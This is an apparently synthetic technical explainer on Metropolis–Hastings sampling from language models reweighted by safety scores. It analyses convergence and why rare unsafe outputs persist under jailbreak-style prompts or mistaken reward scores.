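# Metropolis–Hastings sampling from a language model reweighted by a safety score: what it guarantees about rare unsafe outputs

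## The target distribution and the acceptance rule

Metropolis–Hastings sampling draws random samples from a probability distribution that is too complicated to sample directly. It produces a chain of samples, using the current one to generate a candidate for the next. A formula sets the probability of accepting that candidate. Researchers now use the method to adjust a language model's outputs without training the model further. A scoring function rates each response for safety or quality, and the sampler aims to return responses in proportion to their probability under the model multiplied by their score.

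Metropolis–Hastings is attractive because, under mild conditions, a chain that runs for long enough draws from exactly the intended distribution. But safety depends heavily on rare outputs, because a widely used model answers so many prompts that a one-in-a-million response turns up regularly. Running the chain for longer fixes unsafe responses caused by stopping too early, but not those caused by a score that rates harmful text as safe or by an intended distribution that gives harmful text a small probability.

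### The target

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y, with tokens y₁ to y_N, is the product of these, as Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, write it:

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × … × p(y_N|x, y₁, …, y_N₋₁)

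The model before any reweighting is the base model, p. A safety score s(y) is a non-negative number, higher for safer text. The target distribution π multiplies the two and rescales:

π(y|x) = p(y|x) s(y) / Z, where Z = Σ p(y|x) s(y), summed over all responses y.

The normalising constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and it equals the average score of a response from the base model. Nobody can compute it exactly for a real model, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ responses of exactly 100 tokens.

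A common score is exp(r/β), where r is a reward, usually the output of a second model trained on human preferences, and β is a temperature that sets how much the reward counts. At β = 1, a reward advantage of 3 multiplies a response's odds against another by e³, about 20. At β = 0.5, the same advantage multiplies them by e⁶, about 400. Faria and Smith read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, exp(r/β) as proportional to the likelihood that a person prefers the response, and π as the posterior.

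An exponential score is never zero, so every response the base model can produce has positive probability under the target π. The probability under π of the set U of responses that are in fact unsafe (the tail probability) may be tiny, but it is positive whenever the base model gives U any probability. A score excludes a response only if it is zero for that response. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) studies this case with a score of 1 for text that obeys a formal grammar and 0 for all other text, so π is the base model conditioned on the text obeying the grammar.

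### Why token-by-token sampling fails

Since the base model generates left to right, the obvious plan is to adjust each next-token probability by the score and carry on as usual. The trouble is that the score belongs to finished responses. Let h be the beginning of a response and let c(h) be the average score of all the ways in which the base model might complete it. The target probability that a response begins with h is p(h|x) c(h) / Z. Dividing the expression for h plus one more token v by the expression for h alone gives the correct next-token rule:

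π(v|x, h) = p(v|x, h) × c(hv) / c(h)

Each candidate token thus requires the expected score of everything that could follow it. For the empty prefix, this expected score, c, is Z, so sampling token by token requires the same intractable sum.

A decoder that ignores how likely each token is to lead to valid text does not sample from the target distribution. Suppose two first tokens, A and B, are equally likely, and a continuation is always valid after B but valid with probability only 0.1 after A. A decoder that only blocks tokens from which no valid text can follow will start with A half the time. Samples from the target start with A about 9% of the time (0.05/0.55). Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues saw this effect when they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, for test files for the SQLite database engine. Blocking invalid tokens produced valid files, but drawing more of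 them did not reduce their measured divergence from the target. An earlier method by Park and colleagues estimates c from past samples and is correct in the limit, but it can take thousands of samples even to start converging.

The distinction between local and global normalisation also matters for scores unrelated to grammar. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) draws it for the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole response to a power. Lowering the temperature token by token gives a different distribution. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, point out that under local rescaling a string with a higher overall score can end up with a lower probability.

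For a zero-or-one score, drawing from the base model until a valid response appears samples exactly from the target distribution without a Markov chain. This takes 1/Z draws on average. In the SQLite task, only 2 of 500 draws were valid, and Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues left the method out of their comparison as impractical.

### The algorithm and where its formula comes from

Metropolis, Rosenbluth and colleagues (1953) faced a similar problem in *Equation of State Calculations by Fast Computing Machines*. They wanted to average over arrangements of a few hundred particles, where an arrangement with energy E has probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Placing particles at random and weighting the results was impractical at high density because almost every arrangement had negligible weight. Instead, they moved one particle at a time by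 a small random amount. They always accepted a move that lowered the energy, and they accepted a move that raised it by ΔE with probability exp(−ΔE/kT). Substituting the reward r for −E and β for kT gives the weight exp(r/β).

Their argument required the proposal to be symmetric, meaning that a move from one arrangement to another had to be as likely to be proposed as the move back. Hastings (1970), in *Monte Carlo sampling methods using Markov chains and their applications*, dropped that restriction. This is essential for text because a language model may be far more likely to turn a clumsy answer into a fluent one than the reverse. Let q(y′|y) be the probability that the proposal generates candidate y′ when the current response is y. The algorithm for a language model runs as follows.

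1. Draw a starting response y from the base model, redrawing if its score is zero.
2. Draw a candidate y′ from q(y′|y).
3. Compute the ratio R = π(y′|x) q(y|y′) / [π(y|x) q(y′|y)].
4. Accept with probability min(1, R): the candidate becomes the current response. Otherwise y remains current and counts once more as the next state of the chain.
5. Repeat from step 2, and return the current response after n rounds.

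The formula in step 4 follows from a condition called detailed balance. Imagine a huge number of chains running in parallel, with their current responses spread exactly according to π. Detailed balance requires that, for every pair of responses, as many chains move from y to y′ in one step as move back:

π(y|x) P(y→y′) = π(y′|x) P(y′→y)

Here P is the probability of actually making the move. Summed over all y, the left side is the total probability of arriving at y′, and the right side is π(y′|x), because the probabilities of all moves out of y′, including staying put, sum to one. A population that starts distributed as π therefore stays distributed as π.

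A move takes place when the proposal generates it and the rule accepts it, so P(y→y′) = q(y′|y) a(y, y′), with a the acceptance probability. Substituting this into the balance condition yields

a(y, y′) / a(y′, y) = π(y′|x) q(y|y′) / [π(y|x) q(y′|y)] = R.

Detailed balance fixes only the ratio of the two acceptance probabilities, so more than one rule satisfies it. Rejections waste computation, so the natural choice is to make both probabilities as large as possible. Since neither can exceed 1, the more favourable direction gets probability 1 and the other gets the value that gives the required ratio, which means a move is accepted with probability min(1, R). Hastings also considered Barker's rule, equivalent to R/(1 + R), which satisfies the same condition but accepts a move only half the time when R = 1. He thought the Metropolis choice "may be preferable", but noted that little was known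 about the relative merits of the two.

Writing out π shows why the method is usable at all:

R = [p(y′|x) s(y′) / Z] q(y|y′) / ([p(y|x) s(y) / Z] q(y′|y)) = p(y′|x) s(y′) q(y|y′) / [p(y|x) s(y) q(y′|y)]

Z cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of R. R then depends only on the base model's probabilities for the current and candidate responses, their scores, and the two proposal probabilities. If the proposal is a fresh response from the base model, then q(y′|y) = p(y′|x), the model probabilities cancel too, and R is s(y′)/s(y). A candidate with half the current response's score is then accepted with probability 1/2.

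When step 4 rejects a proposal, the sampler must count the old response again, which is easy to get wrong in code. Metropolis and colleagues pointed out in their first description of the method that leaving out these repeats gives too little weight to the states the chain tends to stay in, which are the ones the target favours.

### What the rule guarantees

The acceptance rule alone guarantees only that each step leaves the target distribution unchanged. It does not by itself establish the stronger claim that the chain eventually converges to the target from any starting point, or that the chain is close to the target after n steps, which is what matters to someone with a fixed computing budget. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026), which introduces the algorithm for a reward-weighted target, derives only invariance from the construction, by showing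 that the chain is reversible.

A chain can leave the target distribution invariant without converging to it. If the proposal always keeps the first word of the current response, detailed balance still holds for every pair of responses, but a chain that starts at a response beginning with "Sure" will never reach one beginning with "Sorry", however the score rates them. *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms* gives abstract examples of this failure and of a second one, in which the chain moves in a fixed cycle. For example, if two responses have equal target probability and the proposal always switches between them, the rule accepts every proposal and the chain alternates between the two forever.

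Convergence requires two conditions that exclude these cases. The chain must be able to reach every response with positive target probability from every other in a finite number of steps (irreducibility), and it must not be confined to a fixed cycle (aperiodicity). *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) states that, for a chain that leaves the target invariant, these conditions are necessary and together sufficient for convergence from all starting points, except possibly a set with target probability zero. The acceptance formula does not guarantee them, and Hastings wrote that irreducibility has to be checked in each application.

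Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues carry out that check for a language model. Their proposal, known as suffix resampling, keeps the beginning of the current response and regenerates the rest. As long as there is some chance of keeping nothing, any valid response can follow any other in a single step. The proposal can also return the response it started from, which rules out a fixed cycle. Together, these two properties ensure that the chain converges.

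The proof requires the proposal to give positive probability to every response in the target, but many systems truncate the model's next-token distribution when they generate text. The experiments in the same paper use a top-p setting of 0.9, which keeps the most likely tokens at each position until their probabilities add up to at least 90% and discards the others. If the target uses the untruncated model, the chain can never reach responses that contain a discarded token, even though they are part of the target. The guarantee then holds only for a target defined by the truncated model, which lacks part of the untruncated model's tail.

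### Closeness after n steps

Even when both conditions hold, the theorem describes only the limit as n goes to infinity. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) invokes it in this standard form, as a "classic fact". Metropolis and colleagues acknowledged that their argument did not establish how quickly the chain approaches that limit. They added that the size of the proposed moves must be chosen carefully, because most large moves are rejected and small ones barely change anything. In their main calculation, about half the moves were rejected.

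Two measures are commonly used to describe how close a chain's distribution μ is to the target π. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that μ and π give to any one event. It equals half the sum of |μ(y) − π(y)| over all responses y and ranges from 0 to 1. KL divergence is the average of log(μ(y)/π(y)) over responses drawn from μ, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero only when the distributions are equal, depends on their order, and is infinite if μ gives positive probability to any response that has zero probability under π.

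The mixing time is the number of steps after which the total variation distance to the target is at most some stated ε, from any start. Textbooks often set ε at 1/4, which is fine for theory but too large to be useful for a rare event. Even at a distance of 0.01, the chain could produce one unsafe response in a hundred when the target calls for one in a million. A useful bound on the probability of an event that rare requires a distance of around a millionth. Each further mixing time at ε = 1/4 halves the bound on the distance, so twenty of them suffice for 10⁻⁶. Applying this result requires knowing the mixing time. For responses of bounded length, the conditions above guarantee that the distance falls at least geometrically, but they don't give the rate.

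Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues also prove that the total variation distance to the target never increases from one step to the next. But this distance is only the largest gap in probability across all events, so the probability of one particular event, such as an unsafe response, can still move away from its target value for a while.

KL divergence is even less sensitive to the tail. If a sampler produces unsafe text with probability 10⁻⁵ where the target has 10⁻⁶, and is otherwise perfect, the KL divergence is about 0.000014 nats, which is too small to detect in any practical experiment. On the program-writing benchmarks of Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, the estimated divergence after ten steps was lower than with blocking invalid tokens by an average factor of between two and five, depending on the proposal. This is decent evidence that the sampler moves towards the target for common outputs.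 But each estimate came from 100 runs and covered only responses that appeared in them, so it could hardly reflect anything with a probability far below 1%.

Hastings warned in 1970 that when a small region of low probability dominates the quantity of interest, a sampler can return a very poor estimate with "a deceptively small standard deviation", even from a seemingly large sample. In the extreme case, a run contains no unsafe responses, and both the estimated risk and its estimated error are zero.

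### Best-of-n and RLHF

Metropolis–Hastings is usually compared with two other methods that use the same base model and reward. One of them, best-of-n, draws n independent responses and returns the one with the highest reward. It is simple and often works well, but it has no fixed target distribution. Faria and Smith show that, under strong assumptions about how rewards are distributed, its output resembles π at a temperature that falls as n grows. Increasing n therefore shifts the distribution towards the responses the reward model rates highest, including any it rates highly by mistake. Running more Metropolis–Hastings steps instead brings the chain closer to a fixed π.

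Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the model's weights instead. People compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training then adjusts a copy of the base model, q, to maximise

average of r(y)/β over responses from q − KL divergence of q from p.

The second term penalises departures from the base model. The exact maximiser is again π, but a trained model only approximates it. Faria and Smith stress that RLHF fits one set of weights to all prompts, which reduces accuracy on individual prompts, whereas a chain works on a single prompt and has to run again for the next one.

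## A worked example with safe and unsafe responses

When a real language model produces unsafe text, it is hard to tell whether the cause is a chain that has not converged, an error in the safety score or the target distribution itself. A model with only two kinds of response can have all three problems and is simple enough to solve with algebra.

### The target's share of unsafe text

Summing π(y|x) = p(y|x) s(y) / Z over the unsafe set U gives the target's tail probability. The sum of p times s over U equals the base model's probability of U times the average score of the unsafe responses it writes, so

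π(U) = p(U) × (mean score on U) / Z.

Since Z is the mean score of all responses, reweighting multiplies the probability of unsafe text by the ratio of its mean score to the overall mean. Dividing this formula by the matching one for safe text removes Z:

π(U) / π(safe) = [p(U) / p(safe)] × [mean score on U / mean score on safe text]

Suppose that 1% of the base model's responses to some prompt are unsafe, and that safe text scores 1 and unsafe text scores 0.001. Reweighting lowers the odds of unsafe text from 1:99 to 1:99,000, so π(U) is about 0.00001.

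The mean in the formula is an ordinary average, so a few large scores can dominate it. If one unsafe response in a thousand mistakenly receives a score of 1, the mean score on U rises from 0.001 to about 0.002, and the target's unsafe probability doubles. The misscored responses then contribute as much to the mean as all the other unsafe responses together.

### A chain that moves between two groups

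Now let every safe response have score 1 and every unsafe response have score ε, a number between 0 and 1. Write u for p(U), the base model's probability of unsafe text. Then Z = uε + 1 − u, and the tail formula becomes

π(U) = uε / (uε + 1 − u).

Each candidate is a fresh response from the base model, drawn independently of the current response, so the acceptance ratio depends only on the two responses' scores. If the current response is unsafe, the chain accepts every candidate, because none has a lower score, and so moves to a safe response with probability 1 − u. If the current response is safe, the chain accepts an unsafe candidate with probability ε. Since a candidate is unsafe with probability u, the chain moves to an unsafe response with probability uε.

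Let a_M be the probability that the chain's response is unsafe after M candidates, counting the starting response as the first, so that a₁ = u. Adding up the two ways of being unsafe after the next candidate gives

a_{M+1} = u a_M + uε (1 − a_M) = uε + u(1 − ε) a_M.

This leaves a_M unchanged only when a_M = π(U). Subtracting π(U) from both sides shows that each step multiplies the remaining gap by u(1 − ε). Call this factor λ. Starting from the base model, the solution is

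a_M = π(U) + (1 − π(U)) λ^M, with λ = u(1 − ε).

The term π(U) is the target's probability of unsafe text, and running more steps doesn't reduce it. The other term is the unsafe probability that comes from stopping early. It shrinks at a rate that depends mainly on the base model, because λ is always below u and making ε very small barely changes λ. A harsher score lowers the target's unsafe probability but doesn't make the chain converge faster.

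### An ordinary prompt, a hostile prompt and a mistaken score

For the ordinary prompt above, u = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, so λ is just under 0.01. The probability of unsafe text is 0.01 with one candidate, about 0.00011 with two and about 0.000011 with three. Under the target distribution, it is 0.0000101. Three candidates are enough, because nearly all the remaining risk would be there even with exact sampling from the target.

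Now suppose a hostile prompt, such as a jailbreak written to get around a model's safety training, makes the base model unsafe with probability 0.9999, and the score penalizes unsafe text much more heavily, with ε = 0.000001. The odds of unsafe text under the target are 9,999 × 0.000001, or about 1 to 100, so the target is about 1% unsafe. But λ is now about 0.9999, so after 17 candidates the chain still returns unsafe text about 99.8% of the time. Reducing that to 2% takes about 45,000 candidates.

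Seventeen draws from this base model include a safe response in only about 0.17% of runs. In the rest, no acceptance rule could return a safe response, because none was drawn. Best-of-n with the same 17 candidates fails just as often.

The usual warning signs are also absent. The rule accepts nearly every candidate because one unsafe response has the same score as another, so the chain appears to move freely when judged by its acceptance rate. Several chains run side by side would also give similar results.

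Even if only one prompt in a thousand is hostile like this one and the rest are ordinary, chains with 17 candidates produce unsafe responses about 0.1% of the time across all prompts. That is roughly fifty times the target's rate of about 0.002%, and almost all of the excess comes from the hostile prompts.

In the last setting, the score is wrong. Suppose a region of unsafe text has base probability 0.000001, and the score mistakenly gives it 100 million, against 1 for everything else. With a score of exp(r/β) and β = 0.1, this happens if the reward model overrates the region by only about 1.84. The odds under the target are 0.000001 × 100,000,000, or 100 to 1, so the target puts 99% of its probability on the region. But 1,000 proposals include text from the region in only about one run in 1,000, so a chain stopped then is far safer than the target. Running the chain longer raises the risk,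 and after a million proposals it returns text from the region about 63% of the time.

The table gives the probability of unsafe text in each setting, which for the mistaken score means the probability of the overrated region.

| Setting | 1 candidate | 3 candidates | 17 candidates | 1,000 candidates | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1% | 0.0011% | 0.0010% | 0.0010% | 0.0010% |
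| Hostile prompt | 99.99% | 99.97% | 99.8% | 90.5% | 1.0% |
| Mistaken score | 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.0017% | 0.1% | 99% |

Both failures follow from a general property of independent proposals. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026), in *Metropolis–Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, derive the exact output distribution after M candidates for any positive score. Writing H_M(y) for the probability that the chain returns y, the result is

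H_M(y) / π(y) = M Z ∫ B(t)^{M−1} dt, with t running from 0 to 1/s(y),

where B(t) is the average of max(0, 1 − t·s) over responses from the base model. The response's own score appears only in the upper limit of the integral. A higher score shortens the range of integration and so lowers the ratio. Relative to the target, an unfinished chain therefore returns too much low-scored text and too little high-scored text. On the hostile prompt the low-scored text is the unsafe text, so stopping early is dangerous. With the mistaken score, the unsafe text has the high score, and stopping early is protective. For safe text in the two-group chain the integral works out to 1 − λ^M, which agrees with the formula for a_M.

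### How fast independent proposals converge

*Rates of Convergence of the Hastings and Metropolis Algorithms* (Mengersen and Tweedie, 1996) proves a theorem that gives the factor λ as a special case. Let b be the smallest value, over all responses, of the proposal probability divided by the target probability. If b is positive, the total variation distance to the target after n steps is at most (1 − b)^n from any starting point. If the ratio has no positive lower bound, the distance does not shrink geometrically.

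When the proposals come from the base model, the ratio p/π for a response y is Z/s(y). Its smallest value is

b = Z / (highest score of any response).

The proof first shows that the chain moves from y to a different response y′ with probability at least b π(y′|x). If the rule is certain to accept y′, the probability of the move is p(y′|x), which meets this bound. Otherwise, multiplying the proposal probability by the acceptance probability gives π(y′|x) × p(y|x)/π(y|x), which also meets it. Similarly, the chain stays at y with probability at least b π(y|x). Each step is therefore equivalent to drawing from the target π with probability b and making some other move the rest of the time. After the first draw from π, later steps keep the distribution at π. The chance of no such draw in n steps is (1 − b)^n.

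The highest score in the two-group chain is 1, so b = Z and 1 − b = u(1 − ε), which is the same λ as before. With the mistaken score, b is about 101 divided by 100 million, or roughly one in a million.

For text of limited length, a positive b always exists. There are finitely many responses, and the target gives probability only to responses that the base model can also produce, so Z/s(y) has a smallest value above zero. But that value can be tiny. Reaching a distance of 0.01 takes 7 steps when b = 0.5, 44 when b = 0.1 and 459 when b = 0.01. If the best response scores e²⁰ times the average, the bound is over two billion steps. Longer responses usually make b smaller, because small differences in probability at each token multiply.

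The bound can also be far too pessimistic about a chain that starts from the base model. Suppose one response has base probability 10⁻³⁰ and score 10¹⁰, and all other text scores 1. Then b is 10⁻¹⁰, which suggests tens of billions of steps. But the target gives that response a probability of only 10⁻²⁰, so the base model is within 10⁻²⁰ of the target before the chain takes a step.

*Exact Convergence Rate Analysis of the Independent Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms* (Wang, 2020) shows that for discrete responses the distance from the worst start is also at least (1 − π(y*)) (1 − b)^n, where y* is a response with the highest score. The rate in the theorem is exact for the worst start, so a sharper proof could not improve it. Wang also proves that every start has the same rate in the long run. With other kinds of proposal, the rate can depend on the start. In Wang's example with small random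 moves, a chain starting near the middle of the space converges faster than one starting at the edge.

But two cases with the same long-run rate can still differ greatly over the first thousand steps. In the example with the single overrated response, the error that decays slowly is only 10⁻²⁰, too small to notice. When the mistaken score covers a whole region, an error of 0.99 decays just as slowly.

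*Quantitative Non-Geometric Convergence Bounds for Independence Samplers* (Roberts and Rosenthal, 2008) gives a lower bound that separates these cases. If a chain starts outside a high-ratio region, its distance from the target after n steps is at least the region's target probability minus the chance that n proposals hit the region at least once. With the mistaken score and 1,000 proposals, the bound is 0.990 − 0.001 = 0.989. On the hostile prompt, where the region is the safe text, the distance is still at least 0.988 after 17 proposals.

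Convergence can be this slow even for simple distributions. One of Roberts and Rosenthal's examples has an exponential target, with density e^(−x), and draws proposals from an exponential distribution that decays faster. If the proposal distribution decays twice as fast, the chain gets within 0.01 of the target in 24 to 50 steps. If it decays five times as fast, the chain needs between 4 and 14 million. For a bell-shaped target and proposals with a fifth of its spread, the chain needs between 5 × 10³² and 10³⁴ steps. The ratio of target to proposal has no upper limit in these slow examples. For text it always has one, but a limit of a billion helps little when only a hundred candidates can be generated.

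For most reward models the theorem gives no usable number, because computing b requires the highest score among all possible responses. Using the highest score seen so far makes the chain seem to converge faster than it does. A score with a known maximum avoids this problem. For example, a classifier's estimated probability that a response is safe cannot exceed 1, so b is at least Z, which can be estimated by averaging the scores of ordinary draws from the base model. On the ordinary prompt the average would be about 0.99, and three steps would be enough to reduce the distance from the target distribution to about a millionth. On the hostile prompt the average would usually be near zero, a clear sign that a short chain can't be trusted.

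Capping every score at 1 would also have limited the damage from the mistaken score. The cap changes the target distribution, and in this case it reduces the overrated region's share from 99% to one in a million. But it also erases real differences between good responses that score above 1.

### Scores of exactly zero

If the current response has a positive score and the candidate's score is zero, the acceptance ratio is zero and the sampler always rejects the candidate. A chain that starts on allowed text therefore never enters flagged text. Unlike the earlier guarantees, this one does not depend on convergence.

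The guarantee covers only text that the score flags. On the ordinary prompt above, one unsafe response in a thousand mistakenly scores 1. Lowering the score of the other unsafe responses from 0.001 to zero cuts the target's unsafe probability from about 0.00002 to about 0.00001. The remaining unsafe responses are ones the score treats as safe, and a longer chain will keep returning them at that rate.

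Zero scores also make the chain harder to start. When the current response is flagged, the acceptance ratio has a zero in its denominator. Mengersen and Tweedie define the acceptance probability as 1 in that case, so the chain accepts every candidate until it reaches allowed text. If the base model produces flagged text with probability f, the chain is still on flagged text after M candidates with probability f^M. For the hostile prompt with ε set to zero, this probability is again about 99.8% after 17 candidates. Redrawing the starting response until its score is positive takes 10,000 draws on average for this prompt.

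Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues avoid the problem in their grammar experiments by generating the starting response and every proposal with a decoder that blocks invalid tokens, so every candidate is valid. This works because a grammar can rule out a bad continuation partway through, which a safety classifier that scores only finished responses cannot do.

A developer could instead start the chain from a stock refusal, which is almost certain to pass the filter. Wang gives an exact formula that covers this choice when the refusal has the highest score of any response. After n proposals, the chain is still on the refusal with probability (1 − b)^n, and otherwise its response is an exact draw from the target. The probability of unsafe text is then

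(1 − (1 − b)^n) × π(U),

which never exceeds the target's own. On the hostile prompt with ε = 0.000001, 17 proposals give a probability of about 0.000017, against 0.998 for a chain that starts from the base model. Both chains are about as far from the target as they can be, with total variation distances close to 1. One nearly always refuses and the other nearly always complies.

The starting response therefore determines which way a short chain errs, and for safety that may matter more than how far the chain is from the target. However, the comparison depends on the refusal's score. A reward model trained largely for helpfulness may score refusals poorly, and a chain that starts from a low-scored response accepts almost any proposal. A system that returns the same refusal 99.8% of the time is also not usefully sampling from the target, even if its operator is happy with the result.

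Independent proposals can at least jump from any allowed response to any other in one step, but small edits may not be able to. *Language Generation via Combinatorial Constraint Satisfaction* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a chain that has to turn "Paris is located in France" into the question "Which country is Paris located in?" by changing one word at a time. Each rule that a sentence breaks, such as the rule that it must be a question, multiplies its score by a small penalty factor. Deleting "is" makes the sentence ungrammatical and takes it further from meeting the rules. The acceptance probability for that edit was 5.93 × 10⁻¹², so the chain would make it about once in 170 billion attempts.

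If the penalty multiplies the probability of forbidden text by exactly zero, the chain can never pass through that text. When every path of single-word edits between two allowed sentences includes forbidden text, the allowed text splits into disconnected sets, and the chain stays in the one where it started. Zhang and colleagues solve this by changing several words in one proposal. For example, moving "is" to the front gives "Is Paris located in France?", a legitimate sentence that breaks no more rules than the original, and the acceptance rule accepts it every time.

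A chain confined to one island can converge within it and still give the wrong rate of unsafe text. Suppose one island holds 90% of the target, and 0.1% of its text is unsafe but unflagged. The other island holds the remaining 10%, and 5% of its text is unsafe but unflagged. The overall unsafe rate is then 0.59%, but a chain that starts on the larger island settles at 0.1%, and one that starts on the smaller island settles at 5%. Running the chains longer doesn't change these rates, and only comparing chains from different starts could expose the problem.

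### From overall error to tail error

On the ordinary prompt, the base model produces unsafe text with probability 0.01, while the target's probability, π(U), is about 0.00001. Reweighting here changes only the balance between safe and unsafe text, so the total variation distance between the base model and the target is 0.01 − 0.0000101, or about 0.00999. The base model is therefore within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the target before the chain takes any steps, although it is unsafe about 990 times as often.

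What matters for a rare event is the error relative to π(U). In the two-group chain the relative excess is

(a_M − π(U)) / π(U) = λ^M (1 − π(U)) / π(U).

Each further candidate multiplies the excess by λ, so the number of candidates needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/π(U). That number is manageable as long as λ is not close to 1. On the ordinary prompt, three candidates bring the excess down to about 10%. With λ = 0.9 and the same π(U), reaching that level takes about 131.

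KL divergence leaves a similar gap. Grouping responses into safe and unsafe can never increase the divergence between two distributions. If the chain is unsafe with probability a and the target with probability t, the overall divergence of the chain from the target is therefore at least

a ln(a/t) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − t)).

This is an equality for the two-group chain. Kurennoy and colleagues show that a chain with independent proposals changes how often each score level appears but keeps the relative probabilities of responses within a level exactly the same as in the target.

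Setting t = 0.00001 and the divergence to 0.1 nats, then solving for a, gives about 0.016. So a chain within 0.1 nats of a target that is unsafe once in 100,000 responses can be unsafe up to about 1.6% of the time, or about 1,600 times as often. No tighter limit follows from the divergence alone. Pinsker's inequality, a common way to convert KL divergence into a bound on total variation distance, gives a looser limit of about 22%. If the 0.1 nats instead measures the divergence of the target from the chain, the limit is about 9.5%.

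The base model's divergence from the target is also small, at 0.059 nats on the ordinary prompt. But the divergence would have to be below about 0.000004 nats to guarantee that a chain is unsafe at most twice as often as a target with π(U) = 0.00001.

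## Editing text by single tokens or whole rewrites

The two-group chain drew every candidate afresh from the base model. The first Metropolis–Hastings samplers for text, built between 2018 and 2023, edited the current sentence instead. Their language models were tiny by today's standards, so their quality scores are mostly of historical interest, but the obstacles they faced do not depend on model size. Small edits are easy to generate but may force the chain through bad text. A full rewrite avoids this but is hard to reverse.

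### Inserting, deleting and replacing words

*CGMH* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) samples from a target that multiplies a language model's probability by constraint scores, the same form as p times s. At each step, the sampler picks a word at random and, with probability 1/3 each, replaces it, deletes it or inserts a new word there. To replace a word, it draws a new one in proportion to the target probability of the resulting sentence. Checking the whole vocabulary would be too slow, so it first discards words that look unlikely given the text before or after them. To insert a word, it adds a placeholder and fills it the same way.

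Replacements always pass the acceptance rule, because the proposal already follows the target. For insertions, write π(y + w) for the target probability of sentence y with word w added at the chosen position. The proposal draws w with probability π(y + w) divided by the sum over all candidate words, and a deletion undoes the move with certainty. Substituting these into the acceptance ratio gives

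R(insert) = Σ π(y + w) / π(y), summed over candidate words w.

The rule therefore compares the current sentence with all its one-word extensions at that position combined, regardless of which word the sampler drew. Deletion uses the inverse ratio. In the paraphrasing experiments, the rule accepted all replacements, 8% to 11% of insertions, and 3% to 5% of deletions.

Miao and colleagues argue that the chain can reach any sentence from any other by deleting every word and inserting new ones. This argument fails when certain keywords must appear, because the path then passes through sentences with target probability zero. There are other paths, such as inserting a second copy of a keyword before deleting the first, but they pass through clumsy text.

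All three experiments selected or filtered the sampler's output instead of returning a plain draw from the target. For sentences built from keywords, the sampler returned the most fluent sentence it found in 100 steps. With one keyword, volunteers rated these sentences 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.32 for a search-based method. For paraphrases, it returned the first sentence that differed enough from the original. For grammar correction, it returned the hundredth sample, but an extra rule rejected candidates with very low likelihood. These choices make sense for producing one good sentence, but the results don't show how often the chain visits bad ones.

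### Why masked models need an acceptance step

BERT, a model Google released in 2018, predicts a hidden token from the words on both sides of it. Masked language models such as BERT are a natural source of single-token edits. A sampler can hide one token at a time, redraw it from BERT's prediction and accept every result. This is Gibbs sampling, and it is correct if all the predictions are conditional probabilities of one joint distribution.

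*Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis–Hastings* (Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021) shows with a two-token example that a model's predictions for each token can be inconsistent with any single distribution over whole texts. Each token is a or b. Given the second token, the model predicts that the first matches it with probability 0.99. Given the first, it predicts that the second is a or b with equal probability. The first prediction makes aa 99 times as likely as ba, and bb 99 times as likely as ab. The second makes ba as likely as bb, so aa must be 9,801 times as likely as ab. But the second prediction also makes aa and ab equally likely.

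A sampler can still redraw tokens from these predictions, but its output depends on the order of updates. The tokens match 99% of the time if the last update was to the first token and 50% of the time if it was to the second. Choosing positions at random gives a match rate of 74.5%.

Goyal and colleagues restore a definite target distribution by giving each sentence y an energy E(y) and making its probability proportional to exp(−E(y)). To compute the energy, they hide each token in turn and add up the masked model's scores. The masked model otherwise only proposes edits, which the Metropolis–Hastings rule accepts or rejects. On German-to-English translation, a chain with this correction scored about 25 on BLEU (a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with a reference translation), compared with 9 without it.

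The acceptance rate in these experiments was about 90%, but only 11% to 13% of steps changed the text because most accepted proposals put the old token back. Hiding several tokens at once raised the share of steps that changed the text to about 40% for translation and 20% for open-ended generation.

A correct sampler can also reveal flaws in the target distribution. Goyal and colleagues found that strings of periods had very low energy, and therefore high probability.

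### Adding attribute classifiers

*Mix and Match* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2022) kept the single-token proposals and added other terms to the energy. BERT's energy is used in place of the base model's probability, a classifier scores an attribute such as positive sentiment, and for revision tasks further terms penalise differences from the original sentence. Each chain made 5 to 15 passes over the text without changing the number of tokens.

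In one task, the chain reversed the sentiment of 1,000 Yelp review sentences while trying to keep their content. An independent classifier classified 83% to 90% of its outputs as successful, depending on the weights, compared with about 80% for two earlier systems trained for style transfer. In a second task, the chain wrote positive or negative text from openings such as "the lake". The independent classifier's label matched the intended sentiment 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 58% to 61% for PPLM, which steers a model through its internal activations. Human judges found the chain's text more fluent than PPLM's in 71% of comparisons at 12 tokens but 47% at 50 tokens.

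The classifier inside the target rated 94% to 96% of the generated texts as having the intended sentiment, a much higher share than the independent classifier did. Some of that gap may come from applying review classifiers to sentences about lakes and chickens, but PPLM's gap was only about half as large. The weights also made the target very sharp. In the Yelp runs, the classifier's term had a weight of 100, which raises its probability to the hundredth power. Other things equal, a sentence rated 0.99 then gets about 14,000 times the weight of one rated 0.90, so small classifier errors can greatly change how often a sentence is sampled.

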